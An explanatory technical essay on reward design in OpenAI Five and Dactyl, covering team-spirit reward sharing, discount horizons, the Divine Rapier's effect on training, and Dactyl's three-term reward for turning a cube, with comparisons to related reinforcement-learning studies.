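In June 2018, OpenAI reported that it raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. The professional commentator Blitz said the program felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". The training run that produced the program that beat the world champions began at the end of that month, and it raised τ from 0.3 to 1. As the program improved, it began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. That would be hard to explain if each hero were rewarded only for its own gold, though nobody tested whether the rise in team spirit caused the change.

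The team also tried choosing τ for each game at random from four fixed values and letting the network observe the choice. They hoped that a mixture of very selfish and very selfless games would encourage the agent to explore different styles. They soon decided it didn't help and switched it off, though some parameters from the attempt stayed in the network.

Rerun, the second full agent, kept τ at 0.3 for its first 13 days, or 15,000 training iterations, and reached a TrueSkill of 210 in that time. OpenAI then raised τ to 0.8 over one or two days. The team planned to raise it to 1 later, but stopped the run before then because Rerun had already matched OpenAI Five's skill. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five without ever training at τ = 1, so superhuman play didn't require full sharing. This doesn't prove that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun also trained in the final environment from the start.

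OpenAI tested team spirit directly only in early training. It measured how many training iterations runs with different values of τ needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. Below a rating of 125, the run with τ = 0 learned fastest. Runs with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run with 0.5 reached 150 and 175 fastest. For comparison, a simple hand-written bot is rated about 105.

The best value rose as the agents improved, which fits the explanation about noise. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that τ = 1 would be best later on, but they ran no comparison at that level. Rerun raised τ at a rating of 210 but could probably have done so sooner, since 0.5 was already ahead of 0.3 at 150. OpenAI's ablations generally used batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. Larger batches average out more noise, so sharing should have done less harm in Rerun than in the small runs. Berner and colleagues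 call Rerun's schedule far from optimized.

### The Divine Rapier

The Divine Rapier caused a problem in Rerun that the original run had not had. It is a powerful weapon that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and any hero, friend or enemy, can then pick it up. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill both fell. OpenAI repeated the experiment without the Rapier, and TrueSkill continued to improve.

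The original run had received the Rapier in November 2018, after its team spirit had reached 1, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this made the difference. An item that can change hands so abruptly makes a hero's future reward more variable, which may keep the network from learning to predict the return reliably.

The formula shows how sharing could dampen the swings. Suppose that whoever holds the Rapier earns 5 extra points. If the owner dies and a teammate picks it up, the original owner loses 3.5 points of expected reward at τ = 0.3, 1 point at τ = 0.8 and nothing at τ = 1 (full sharing). If an enemy picks it up, the corresponding losses are 4.8, 2.8 and 2 points, because the enemy team's average reward also rises.

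The run without the Rapier is good evidence that the item caused the decline, but the role of team spirit is less certain. The original agent had trained for five months before it first encountered the Rapier, whereas Rerun had the item from the start. That experience alone might explain why only the original agent coped with the item. A run from scratch with both the Rapier and τ = 1 would help separate the effect of team spirit from that of experience, but Berner and colleagues do not report one.

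### Mixing selfish and shared reward in other systems

The closest later test is in *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026), which used StarCraft units fighting five against five. All five units shared one network trained with a form of PPO, as in OpenAI Five. Units rewarded in proportion to the damage they did won 48 percent of their games against the built-in opponent, and units that all received the team's average reward won 39 percent. When the network could not see a unit's own type, the win rates fell to 39 and 24 percent. With three runs per condition, the first difference is well within the variation between runs, while the second is clearer. Training lasted only 4 million steps, so the result supports OpenAI's choice of a low τ early in training but provides little evidence about the choice of τ late in training.

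Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used OpenAI's sharing rule in another form. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, which is the same as team spirit with s = 1 − τ + τ/n. They first trained seven agents on their own rewards alone, then increased the sharing step by step. In one game, the agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left. The total harvest rose from 295 at a τ of about 0.78 to 540 at about 0.82, and more sharing brought no further gain. In a second game, apples grow only while someone keeps a river clean, and the best result came at a τ of about 0.88. One agent in that game came to clean full-time, picking no apples and getting all its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

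Full sharing did about as well as these values when Willis and colleagues raised τ gradually. When they skipped the gradual increase and started from agents that had learned the game alone, partial sharing gave the best results in both games. They suggest that a larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier and discourages "lazy" agents, which do little and collect reward for their teammates' work. Both games have a conflict between personal and common interest. In a third game, which turned out to have no such conflict, sharing slightly reduced the total.

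*Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) mixed the team's reward, weighted by α, with each agent's personal preference about how to do the task, weighted by 1 − α. It showed that the best joint action can remain stable when α is well below 1. If switching to another action raises an agent's preference reward by 1 but lowers the team's reward by 3, the agent has no reason to switch once α exceeds 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. In an experiment where four predators had to surround their prey on a grid, the best values of α were between 0.09 and 0.35, and the predators caught the prey in about 18 steps, less than half as many as with the strongest baseline.

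This is weaker evidence that selfishness helps than it looks, because three of the four preferences came from existing policies that could already catch the prey. The personal reward therefore also taught the agents how to do the task, much as a shaped reward would. However, Durugkar and colleagues found that agents giving partial weight to random preferences still did better than agents trained on the team reward alone. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) likewise reports that a population of agents earned over 30 percent more when they partly pursued personal or subgroup goals.

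OpenAI used the same team spirit, τ, for all five heroes, although some heroes mainly fight and others mainly support. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) found that groups whose members shared reward to different degrees learned policies that generalized better than those of uniform groups. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a two-agent game in which separate weights give a team return of −1.5, while the best common weight gives about −1.56. Separate weights help in this game only if each agent gets the right one, since swapping them lowers the return to −1.75.

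Recent work on teams of language models often starts with fully shared rewards. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained up to nine copies of one model to work together as a manager and specialists. Every copy learned from the same collective result, with no estimate of who had contributed what, which amounts to τ = 1 from the beginning. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The copies started from a pretrained language model that had already learned from examples of the work, so they had less need of the individual rewards that a low τ gave OpenAI's heroes early in training. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual rewards, so it remains unknown whether making rewards partly individual would have helped.

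A team can also share reward without averaging it. *s$^3$* (2026) rewards a whole team of language models if at least one member finds the correct answer, minus a penalty of up to a quarter of that reward for the text they generate. An average would reward each member for being right itself, which would encourage all of them to solve the problem separately and then argue toward a consensus. A Dota team has less of this problem because its heroes earn gold and experience in different places, and the average counts all of it.

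## The discount horizon and how it was lengthened

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. OpenAI changed it during training, as it did with team spirit, the setting for how much a hero's reward depends on its teammates. At first, rewards more than a minute or two away counted for little. By the end of OpenAI Five's training, a reward 14 minutes away still had more than a third of the weight of an immediate one.

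### Converting γ into seconds

Discount factors near 1 are hard to compare by eye. The values 0.998 and 0.9997 look almost the same, but a reward five minutes away keeps 1 percent of its weight under the first and 51 percent under the second. Berner and colleagues therefore convert γ into a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time between decisions. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame at 30 frames per second, so T is 4/30, or 0.133 seconds.

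The horizon formula, T/(1 − γ), comes from adding up the discount weights, where T is the length of a step in seconds. A hero that earns 1 point at every step forever has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Without discounting, it would earn the same total in 1/(1 − γ) steps, or T/(1 − γ) seconds. With γ = 0.998, this is 500 steps, or about 67 seconds.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with less weight the further away they are. A reward t seconds away is t/T steps away, so its weight is γ^(t/T), which is very close to e^(−t/H) when γ is near 1. The weight is 37 percent at a delay of H, 14 percent at 2H and 5 percent at 3H. Its half-life is H × ln 2, or about 0.69H.

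In June 2018, OpenAI reported half-lives, whereas the later paper uses horizons. For γ = 0.998, the half-life of 46 seconds is equivalent to a horizon of 67 seconds. For γ = 0.9997, the half-life is about five minutes and the horizon is 444 seconds. The final horizon of 840 seconds is therefore slightly less than twice the longest one in the 2018 post, although comparing it with the five-minute half-life makes it look nearly three times as long.

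OpenAI calculated that the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was only 0.5 seconds. Such comparisons depend partly on how often a program acts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026), a study of engine control, keeps the horizon fixed in physical time and points out that if the program acts more often, credit must be divided among more actions. A horizon of 180 seconds covers 1,350 of OpenAI Five's decisions, but would have covered 5,400 if the program had acted on every frame.

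### A win half an hour away

The table shows how much a win 30 minutes away counts at different horizons. The last column gives the amount of gold that would be worth as much to a hero if received now. It assumes that the hero is ten minutes into a 40-minute game and that teammates don't share rewards.

| Horizon | γ | Half-life | Weight of the win | Equivalent in gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 seconds | 0.998 | 46 seconds | 2 × 10⁻¹² | practically none |
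| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 2.1 minutes | 0.00005 | 0.06 |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 4.2 minutes | 0.007 | 9 |
| 444 seconds | 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 0.017 | 24 |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 0.12 | 163 |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 42 minutes | 0.61 | 842 |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 30 minutes away has a weight of e^(−10) and is worth less than a tenth of one unit of gold. The agent therefore pursues the shaped terms for most of the game, and the win matters only toward the end. Five minutes before the win, its weight is 0.19 with a horizon of 180 seconds and 0.70 with a horizon of 840 seconds.

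The longer horizon also increases the value of future gold and towers, but by less. The time factor, which shrinks the shaped terms as a game goes on, works like a second discount with a horizon of about 1,175 seconds. Together, the two discounts give the shaped terms a horizon of 156 seconds when H is 180 and 490 seconds when H is 840. If a hero gains 100 gold per minute more than its opponents in a game that ends in a win after 30 minutes, the whole gold lead is worth 1.6 points at the start when H is 180 and 4.8 points when H is 840. The win is worth 0.0002 and 0.59 points, respectively. Even at H = 840, the longest horizon that OpenAI used for the full agent, the gold lead is worth about eight times as much as the win.

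### Reasons to start short

A longer horizon makes the return noisier. If the reward at every step contains independent noise of equal variance, the variance of the return is proportional to 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or roughly H/(2T), so raising the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds multiplies the variance by 14. The benefit of a well-timed last hit arrives within seconds and barely changes with the horizon, so detecting it in the raw return would take about 14 times as many samples.

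OpenAI Five used Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) instead of learning from raw returns. GAE combines the rewards of the next few steps with the network's prediction of what will follow. OpenAI set GAE's λ parameter to 0.95, so actual rewards count mainly over the next 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds. The machines that played the training games also sent their data in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. An event ten minutes away can therefore affect the policy only through the predicted return. For example, killing an important enemy hero should raise the prediction at once, and PPO then reinforces the actions that led to the kill.

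This removes much of the noise but requires good predictions. At a horizon of 840 seconds, the network has to predict about 14 minutes of reward while the policy that produces it keeps changing. An untrained agent gains little from trying, because its heroes wander around and hardly any of their actions have a predictable effect ten minutes later. Rerun's estimates of its chance of winning, which it learned in a similar way, improved during training, although those from iteration 5,000 already gave some indication of which positions were good.

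*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) uses the same feature of PPO to explain why potential-based shaping affects learning. The shaping terms nearly cancel over a whole episode, but PPO learns from single rewards and short sums, in which they do not.

A short horizon can also improve the final policy when data is limited. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied a planner that estimates from samples how an environment responds to actions, then computes the best policy for that estimate. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so (barring ties) the same policy is best however the environment responds. As γ rises, more policies can be best, which gives the planner more opportunity to choose one that merely fits the errors in its data. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the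 1,024 possible policies can be best when γ is close enough to 1.

Their bound on the resulting loss shows the trade-off. Let N = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon in steps and N* the horizon on which the policy will be judged. With high probability,

loss ≤ R(N* − N) + 2RN²√(L/2n),

where R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples for each action in each state, and L is a logarithmic term that grows with the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and the second is the cost of errors in the data. Doubling N quadruples the second term even if L stays the same, and it takes 16 times as much data to bring it back down. In 1,000 randomly generated problems judged at γ = 0.99, the best planning discount was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data.

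The bound does not give OpenAI Five a horizon, because OpenAI Five did not plan with an estimated model and had an enormous supply of games. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst set a closer precedent in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), where they raised γ while a network learned to play Atari games. They reduced 1 − γ by 2 percent after every 250,000 steps and reached γ = 0.99 after 20 million steps. This implies that γ started near 0.95, so the horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100. The network learned faster than with a constant γ of 0.99 in four of five games, and about as fast in the fifth. The average score in Q*bert rose from 7,960 to 13,031.

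Raising γ during training proved risky in Seaquest. Two of five runs scored above 11,000, but the other three scored about 2,570, lower than any run with a constant γ. François-Lavet and colleagues explain that a low discount factor reduces exploration and can trap the agent in a local optimum. OpenAI's agents had a similar problem at one stage, when all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources of the other lanes.

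When François-Lavet and colleagues let γ rise above 0.99, scores fell sharply because the network overestimated future rewards. Their algorithm, a deep Q-network, bases each prediction on the highest of its own predictions for the next step, which favors overestimates. PPO does not take this maximum, which may be one reason OpenAI could raise γ much further.

### The schedules

In the run that OpenAI described in June 2018, the discount factor γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997. In the ten-month run that followed, the horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds. Sixty seconds corresponds to γ = 0.9978, so both runs began at almost the same setting. The team adjusted settings like this one when progress leveled off, and later reversed some of the changes. γ stayed fixed in Dactyl, which had a much shorter task.

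Rerun followed a simpler schedule, with a horizon that started at 180 seconds and rose to 360 on day 20, the change being spread over one or two days. Its TrueSkill was then 232, so it had already become very strong while giving almost no weight to a win half an hour away. This is good evidence that the shaped terms were effective. By day 42 Rerun was rated 258, slightly above the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions.

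OpenAI had planned to raise Rerun's horizon to 840 seconds as well, but stopped the run before doing so. Berner and colleagues conclude that the step from 360 to 840 seconds was ultimately not important, since Rerun matched OpenAI Five without it. They still expected Rerun to keep improving, partly because its horizon had not yet reached 840 seconds.

### Testing longer horizons

OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with different horizons, including one run at 180 seconds for comparison. The researchers then measured how often each new version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates up to the longest ones tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. Berner and colleagues conclude that their training method could assign credit correctly over periods that long.

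The result is good evidence that lengthening the horizon helped, but the reason is unclear. The agent may have learned to plan further ahead, or it may have played better because the reward for winning now counted for more relative to gold and towers. Changing γ affects both the horizon and the relative weight of winning. Raising the reward for winning while keeping the horizon at 180 seconds could separate the two explanations.

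The experiment also doesn't show whether the horizon had to start short. OpenAI expected only skilled agents to plan for the long term, so it used an agent that was already trained and did not compare it with one trained at a 12-minute horizon from the beginning.

In 2018, OpenAI saw a sign of long-term planning in how the agents gave up gold to group together and attack towers. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because every hero receives a reward as soon as a tower falls. A horizon of a few minutes could therefore be enough for the agents to learn this behavior.

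In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, for 8 billion steps at various discount factors. Performance rose steadily up to γ = 0.9995, a horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed above that, probably because the estimates of the return became too noisy. OpenAI Five's 840-second horizon equals 6,300 steps. Its very large batches and the gradual lengthening of its horizon may have helped it avoid such a collapse, but the games differ too much to be sure.

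### Shaping instead of a long horizon

A good shaped reward reduces the need to look far ahead. If gold and towers are reliable signs of a coming win, an agent that collects them over the next three minutes will often do what a more far-sighted agent would do. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return obtainable from state s, and a weight w between 0 and 1. The agent then trains with

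new reward = r + (1 − w)γh(s′)

new discount factor = wγ.

Setting w = 1 gives the original problem, while at w = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. Training starts with a lower w and raises it toward 1, so the horizon grows and the heuristic has less and less influence.

Shortening the horizon does no harm if the heuristic is exactly right, but if it is wrong, the agent may learn the wrong policy, even though it learns faster. Adding the same constant to every state's heuristic makes no difference, since only comparisons between states matter. In an example with ten states in a row, the returns of a random policy made a good heuristic because they followed the same trend as the best possible returns. The returns of a short-sighted policy made a bad one, even though that policy had a higher return from the starting state.

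Cheng and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping alone does not shorten the problem, since the agent still uses the original γ and must work out long-term effects. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that received −1 at every step until it reached a target. An ordinary learning algorithm made little progress, with or without a potential-based bonus. With a shorter horizon and a heuristic based on the distance to the target, the same algorithm learned the task much faster. Shortening the horizon without a heuristic did not help in their other robot tasks, so the method needed both parts. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) likewise combines a potential with a reduced discount factor that rises again during training.

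OpenAI's approach resembles this method, with the reward table serving as the heuristic. But Cheng and colleagues' agent ends up training on the original task, whereas OpenAI's reward table did not fade out as the horizon grew. OpenAI Five still earned points for gold and towers at a horizon of 840 seconds, so lengthening the horizon gave winning more influence without making it the only goal.

Later experiments support the link between frequent rewards and short horizons. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) placed 40 rewards in two clusters on a grid. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the clusters were compact and 32 when the rewards were more spread out. It also grew when there were fewer rewards. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures a task's difficulty by how far ahead an algorithm must search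 to find a good action. This measure accurately predicted how much shaping would speed up PPO.

Extra rewards may explain some successes that look like long-term planning. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers had generally expected long games to require something like hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets goals for another. Matthews and colleagues built such a system for NetHack, with an upper policy that chose how to weight several reward functions for a lower one. It beat ordinary PPO even when the upper policy's discount factor was close to 0.99. They attribute the advantage to better exploration rather than planning further ahead.

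Long tasks without intermediate rewards require a long horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering γ is not feasible when a task is long and its rewards are sparse. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats γ = 1, which means no discounting, as PPO's standard setting for training language models to reason. When OpenAI trained a Dota agent on wins and losses alone, it set the horizon to one hour.

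## Dactyl's reward for turning a cube in the hand

Dactyl's reward has three terms, compared with 21 in OpenAI Five's table. Dactyl has no teammates to share rewards with and no opponents whose rewards need subtracting, and its discount factor stays the same throughout training. The angle through which the block still has to turn also provides a natural measure of progress, which Dota lacks.

### The three terms

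Whatever the block's current orientation, a single rotation about some axis would bring it to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the angle of this rotation as the distance d from the target. It is 0 when the two orientations match and can be at most π radians, or 180 degrees. At every step, the hand receives

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁,

where dₜ is the angle before the step and dₜ₊₁ the angle after it. Turning the block 0.1 radians closer to the target earns 0.1 points, and turning it 0.1 radians away costs 0.1. The hand also receives 5 points for reaching the target, to within 0.4 radians, and loses 20 points when it drops the block.

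Suppose the target is 90 degrees away, or 1.57 radians. Turning the block to the edge of the tolerance earns 1.57 − 0.4 = 1.17 points for progress, and reaching the target adds 5, for a total of 6.17. A drop therefore cancels the reward for about three targets:

| Angle to the target | Reward for progress | Total with the bonus of 5 | Targets needed to make up for a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees | 0.39 | 5.39 | 3.7 |
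| 90 degrees | 1.17 | 6.17 | 3.2 |
| 180 degrees | 2.74 | 7.74 | 2.6 |

The unit of the angle implicitly sets how much progress counts relative to the other rewards. If the angle were measured in degrees, the same 90-degree turn would earn 67 points for progress, so a hand that turned the block most of the way and then dropped it would still earn a positive total reward. The overall size of the rewards matters much less, because the training code rescales its estimates of how good each action was before it updates the policy. In effect, the designers had to choose how much a reached target and a dropped block should each count relative to a radian of progress.

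Few manipulation tasks allow such a short reward. OpenAI gives the example of stacking blocks with a robot arm, where a similar reward would have to cover the arm's distance from the block, its angle of approach, whether it lifts the block, and the block's distance from its destination. Dactyl starts with the block on its palm, so it needs no reward for reaching it. It also needs no separate reward for holding the block, since it can hardly turn a block it has dropped.

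### What a drop costs

Each training episode starts with the block on the palm in a random orientation. The simulator moves the hand at random for 100 steps (8 seconds) and discards the attempt if the block falls during that time. The policy then controls the hand until a drop, the 50th target or the 8-second limit ends the episode.

Running out of time carries no penalty, so a hand that only holds the block earns 0. Suppose that every attempt at a target 90 degrees away ends either in success, with probability p, or in a drop. The expected reward is 6.17p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 76 percent, so a less reliable hand would do better to keep still. It could also turn the block part of the way and collect the reward for progress, but 0.3 radians of progress justifies only a 1.5 percent risk of a drop. The trained policies evidently didn't settle for holding the block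 still. Andrychowicz and colleagues don't report whether a smaller penalty for drops would have made learning faster.

When a skilled hand drops the cube, it loses more from the episode ending than from the 20-point penalty. With γ = 0.998 and steps of 80 milliseconds, the horizon is 0.08 / 0.002 = 40 seconds. If the hand reaches a target 90 degrees away every five seconds, its future rewards early in an episode total about 46 points after discounting. A drop at that stage therefore loses it about 66 points, including the penalty. Running out of time loses it the same 46 points, which gives a skilled hand a strong reason to keep moving.

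Unlike OpenAI Five, Dactyl had little need for a longer horizon later in training. Its 40-second horizon was already five times the time limit for reaching a target, so a reward that arrived just before the limit kept 82 percent of its weight.

The progress term also suits the way PPO learns. As in OpenAI Five, PPO relies on actual rewards mainly over the next 20 steps, or 1.6 seconds for the hand. The reward for progress arrives on the next step, so it can reinforce a single useful finger movement. The bonus and the penalty often come later, and then they affect the policy mainly through the predicted return. To make this prediction easier, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the network that predicts the return exact information from the simulator, including joint angles and velocities that the policy never receives. This was possible because the robot doesn't need that network after training.

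### Turning back and forth

A bonus for progress can tempt an agent to go in circles, as the simulated bicycle did. Dactyl's progress term avoids this because it charges for every movement away from the target. Over n steps, the rewards for progress add up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ.

The intermediate angles cancel. If the hand turns the block 0.5 radians closer to the target orientation and then 0.5 radians back, it earns 0.5 and then loses 0.5, however often it repeats the movement.

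Turning the cube toward the target and then back earns slightly more than zero after discounting, because the gain comes before the loss. If each half of the movement takes about a second, one full cycle is worth about 0.012 points after discounting. Repeating it until the 8-second limit earns about 0.04 points, less than a hundredth of the bonus for reaching the target.

This remainder shows how close the term is to potential-based shaping. With the potential Φ = −d, the exact formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives

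F = dₜ − γdₜ₊₁.

Dactyl's term leaves out the factor γ, so it equals F − (1 − γ)dₜ₊₁, the exact shaping term minus a small penalty for the angle that remains. For a block 90 degrees from its target, the penalty is 0.003 points per step, or about 0.04 per second. It slightly favors getting close to the target sooner, which the designers wanted anyway.

Dactyl's reward differs more from exact shaping when the hand reaches a target and a new one replaces it. If the new target is 90 degrees away, the potential falls, and an exact potential-based reward would subtract the 1.17 points that the hand had just earned for progress. Dactyl's formula compares the angles before and after a movement with the same target, so the hand keeps those points. This makes a distant target worth slightly more than a near one, but the hand can do little to exploit the difference, because the simulator picks targets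 at random and the hand can collect the reward for approaching each one only once. Dactyl also keeps the reward for partial progress if time runs out halfway to a target, whereas under exact shaping that progress would bring no lasting advantage.

Later work suggests that the progress term can replace much of the rest of the reward. *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023) started training with a reward that included terms for success and drops, then switched to one based only on changes in the object's orientation and position. A falling cube moves away from the hand, so the position term already penalizes drops. One reason the paper gives for preferring the simpler reward is that its total is easier to interpret.

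*Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects* (2024) also rewards the drop in angle, but counts at most 0.1 radians per step. Turning toward the target faster than this adds no reward, while turning away still incurs the full penalty. The cap makes the hand turn objects slowly, which helps when the policy moves from the simulator to a robot. Dactyl has no such cap, and its discounting and time limit both favor speed. Other projects have added more terms, such as rewards for fingertip contact and natural finger movements in *PTLD* (2026).

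### Results and grasps

The number of targets reached in a row varied widely between trials. The median was 50 and the mean 43.4 in 100 simulated trials, compared with a median of 13 and a mean of 18.8 in ten trials on the robot. The robot's best trial reached the maximum of 50, and its worst ended after one target. Over the ten trials, the robot reached 188 targets and failed nine times, or about once in every 22 attempts.

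These figures come from trials with a motion-tracking system that located the block precisely. When the policy relied on cameras instead, the medians were 33 in simulation and 11.5 on the robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues continued training the policy with an octagonal prism. This required no new measure of progress, since the angle to a target orientation doesn't depend on the object's shape. The prism's medians were 30 in simulation and 5 on the robot. With a ball, the robot managed only a few rotations in a row. The researchers suggest that the simulator had not varied the properties that affect rolling, or that a ball is more sensitive to small irregularities such as screw holes in the hand.

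A policy that performs almost perfectly in simulation has learned to collect the reward there, so its lower scores on the robot point mainly to differences between the simulator and reality. Such gaps remain common. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tested cube turning with a different robot hand, the LEAP Hand, and its best policy averaged 2.0 consecutive successes on the robot, far below its results in simulation.

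The policies also developed grasps that people use. They pinched the block between two fingertips, held it with three or more fingers, pivoted it between two fingers and let gravity help turn it. Andrychowicz and colleagues used no human demonstrations, and they write that they "do not encode any prior into the reward function", which has no terms for fingers, contact or grip.

For precise grips, the policies tended to use the little finger where people usually use the index or middle finger, probably because the robot's little finger has an extra joint. A reward for imitating the usual human pinch would have discouraged this choice. The policies' grasps may otherwise resemble human ones largely because the robot hand has a thumb and four fingers arranged like a person's.

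The reward does contain some prior knowledge in a broader sense, since its designers decided that a smaller angle means progress. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, had warned that dense rewards can favor moving an object straight toward its goal when it would be better to grasp it properly first. Dactyl's progress term penalizes such detours only slightly. Turning the block 0.3 radians the wrong way to get a better grip, and turning it back a second later, loses less than 0.01 points after discounting. Changing the grip without turning the block loses only time.

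### The wrist joint

On the real robot, policies most often failed by dropping the block while tilting the wrist downward. The joint that tilts the wrist also broke more often than any other, probably because it carries the largest load. A designer could have penalized tilting the wrist, but the penalty would have had to be large enough to stop the tilting without making the policy avoid useful movements.

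Andrychowicz and colleagues instead locked the joint and did not change the reward. On the robot, the median number of targets reached per trial rose from 13 to 28.5, and the mean rose from 18.8 to 26.4. The worst of the ten trials now reached nine targets, and the robot failed about once in 30 attempts. The policy also handled the block more deliberately and often used human-like grasps.

Ten trials per policy are too few to establish the size of the improvement, because results varied widely within each group. The team also ran the two sets of trials at different times, and repairs in between may have changed the robot. The locked-wrist policy also had more training, because it failed to learn properly from scratch and the team instead started from a policy already trained with a movable wrist. The reward that worked for the original hand was evidently not enough to train a policy from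 scratch on the same task with one fewer joint.

Locking the wrist made almost no difference in simulation, where the mean was 43.4 with a movable wrist and 44.2 with a locked one. The simulated reward therefore did little to discourage the tilting that caused trouble on the robot, and the engineers found the problem only by watching the real hand. A wrist penalty would have used the reward to compensate for a fault in the simulator.

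### Reuse for the Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) say they used the same reward for a much harder task, although the distance now had to cover the cube's faces as well as its overall orientation.

The reward contained no term for solving the puzzle. Kociemba's solver, an ordinary computer program, computed the sequence of moves, and the hand had to carry them out one by one. The designers therefore avoided a difficult shaping problem. A reward for the number of correctly placed colors, for example, would often have been misleading, because solving a Rubik's cube usually requires temporarily breaking up parts already in order.

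The designers also limited the goals to two kinds, because they had found that the hand could turn the top face far more easily than any other. A rotation turned the top face by 90 degrees, and a flip brought another face to the top. To turn a side face, the hand flipped the cube and then rotated the new top face.

During training, a short procedure generated these goals at random:

1. It checked whether one face pointed upward, within 0.4 radians, and whether all six faces were within 0.1 radians of a straight position.
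2. If both were true, it chose a rotation with a probability of 50 percent, either clockwise or counterclockwise.
3. Otherwise it chose a flip to a random orientation with one face pointing upward. The goal of a flip also included straightening any crooked faces, since a crooked face can block the others from turning.

The reward for rotating a face depended on a goal that people had designed to be achievable. Each goal specified the angles of all six faces, so accidentally turning the wrong face would increase the distance to the goal and reduce the reward. On the robot, the best policies usually corrected such mistakes by turning the wrong face back before continuing, even though nobody gave them a new goal.

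The time limits were also longer. The block task now allowed 400 steps (32 seconds) per goal, four times as long as in 2018. The Rubik's cube task allowed 64 seconds, or 128 seconds when training started from scratch, which gave an untrained policy more time to complete a difficult face rotation by chance. The team left γ at 0.998, so a reward at the end of the 64 seconds was discounted to 20 percent of its value. The best policy was usually much faster, taking about 7 seconds per flip and 12 per rotation on the robot.

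For the main test, Akkaya and colleagues used a fixed scramble that required 26 face rotations and 17 flips, or 43 successes in a row. The hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard for the hand as solving it. In ten trials, the best policy completed half the sequence six times and the whole sequence twice. In these trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply those angles as well, the hand completed half the sequence twice and never finished it.

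The reuse is good evidence that the three-part formula was not specific to turning a block. Even with the formula fixed, the choice of goals, the measure of distance and the time limits affected what the hand could earn reward for, and people designed each of them for the new task.

### Where the manual tuning went

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) suggests that the difficulty lay in moving from simulation to a physical hand. The team began in May 2017 and had a simulated hand solving the cube by July. A year later, the real hand could still only turn a block, and it did not fully solve the cube until 2019.

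Practical differences between the two kinds of experiment help explain this. In a simulator with fixed physical properties, a policy learned to turn the block in about 1.5 hours of computing, so a faulty reward would have shown up quickly. Varying the properties raised the training time to about 50 hours. The policy then had to run on a robot that often broke, and each repair could slightly change how the robot behaved.

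The researchers first recorded how the real fingers moved and adjusted 264 parameters of the simulated hand to match. They then chose a range for each property that the simulator varied. They also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as delayed actions and slack in the tendons. Removing parts of this variation greatly reduced the number of targets that the policies reached on the robot:

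| Training environment | Median targets in a row on the robot |
|---|---|
| All variations | 13 |
| Without noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| Without variation in physical properties | 2 |
| Without the added effects | 2 |
| Without any variation | 0 |

The experiment changed the simulator but not the reward, and the median still ranged from 0 to 13. Neither team published a comparable experiment that changed the reward, so it is unclear how much the values 5 and −20 mattered or how many alternatives the designers tried. The evidence that the simulator took more work is still strong. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the 2018 results to "multiple months of iterative manual tuning" of the variations, and describe no similar effort for the reward.

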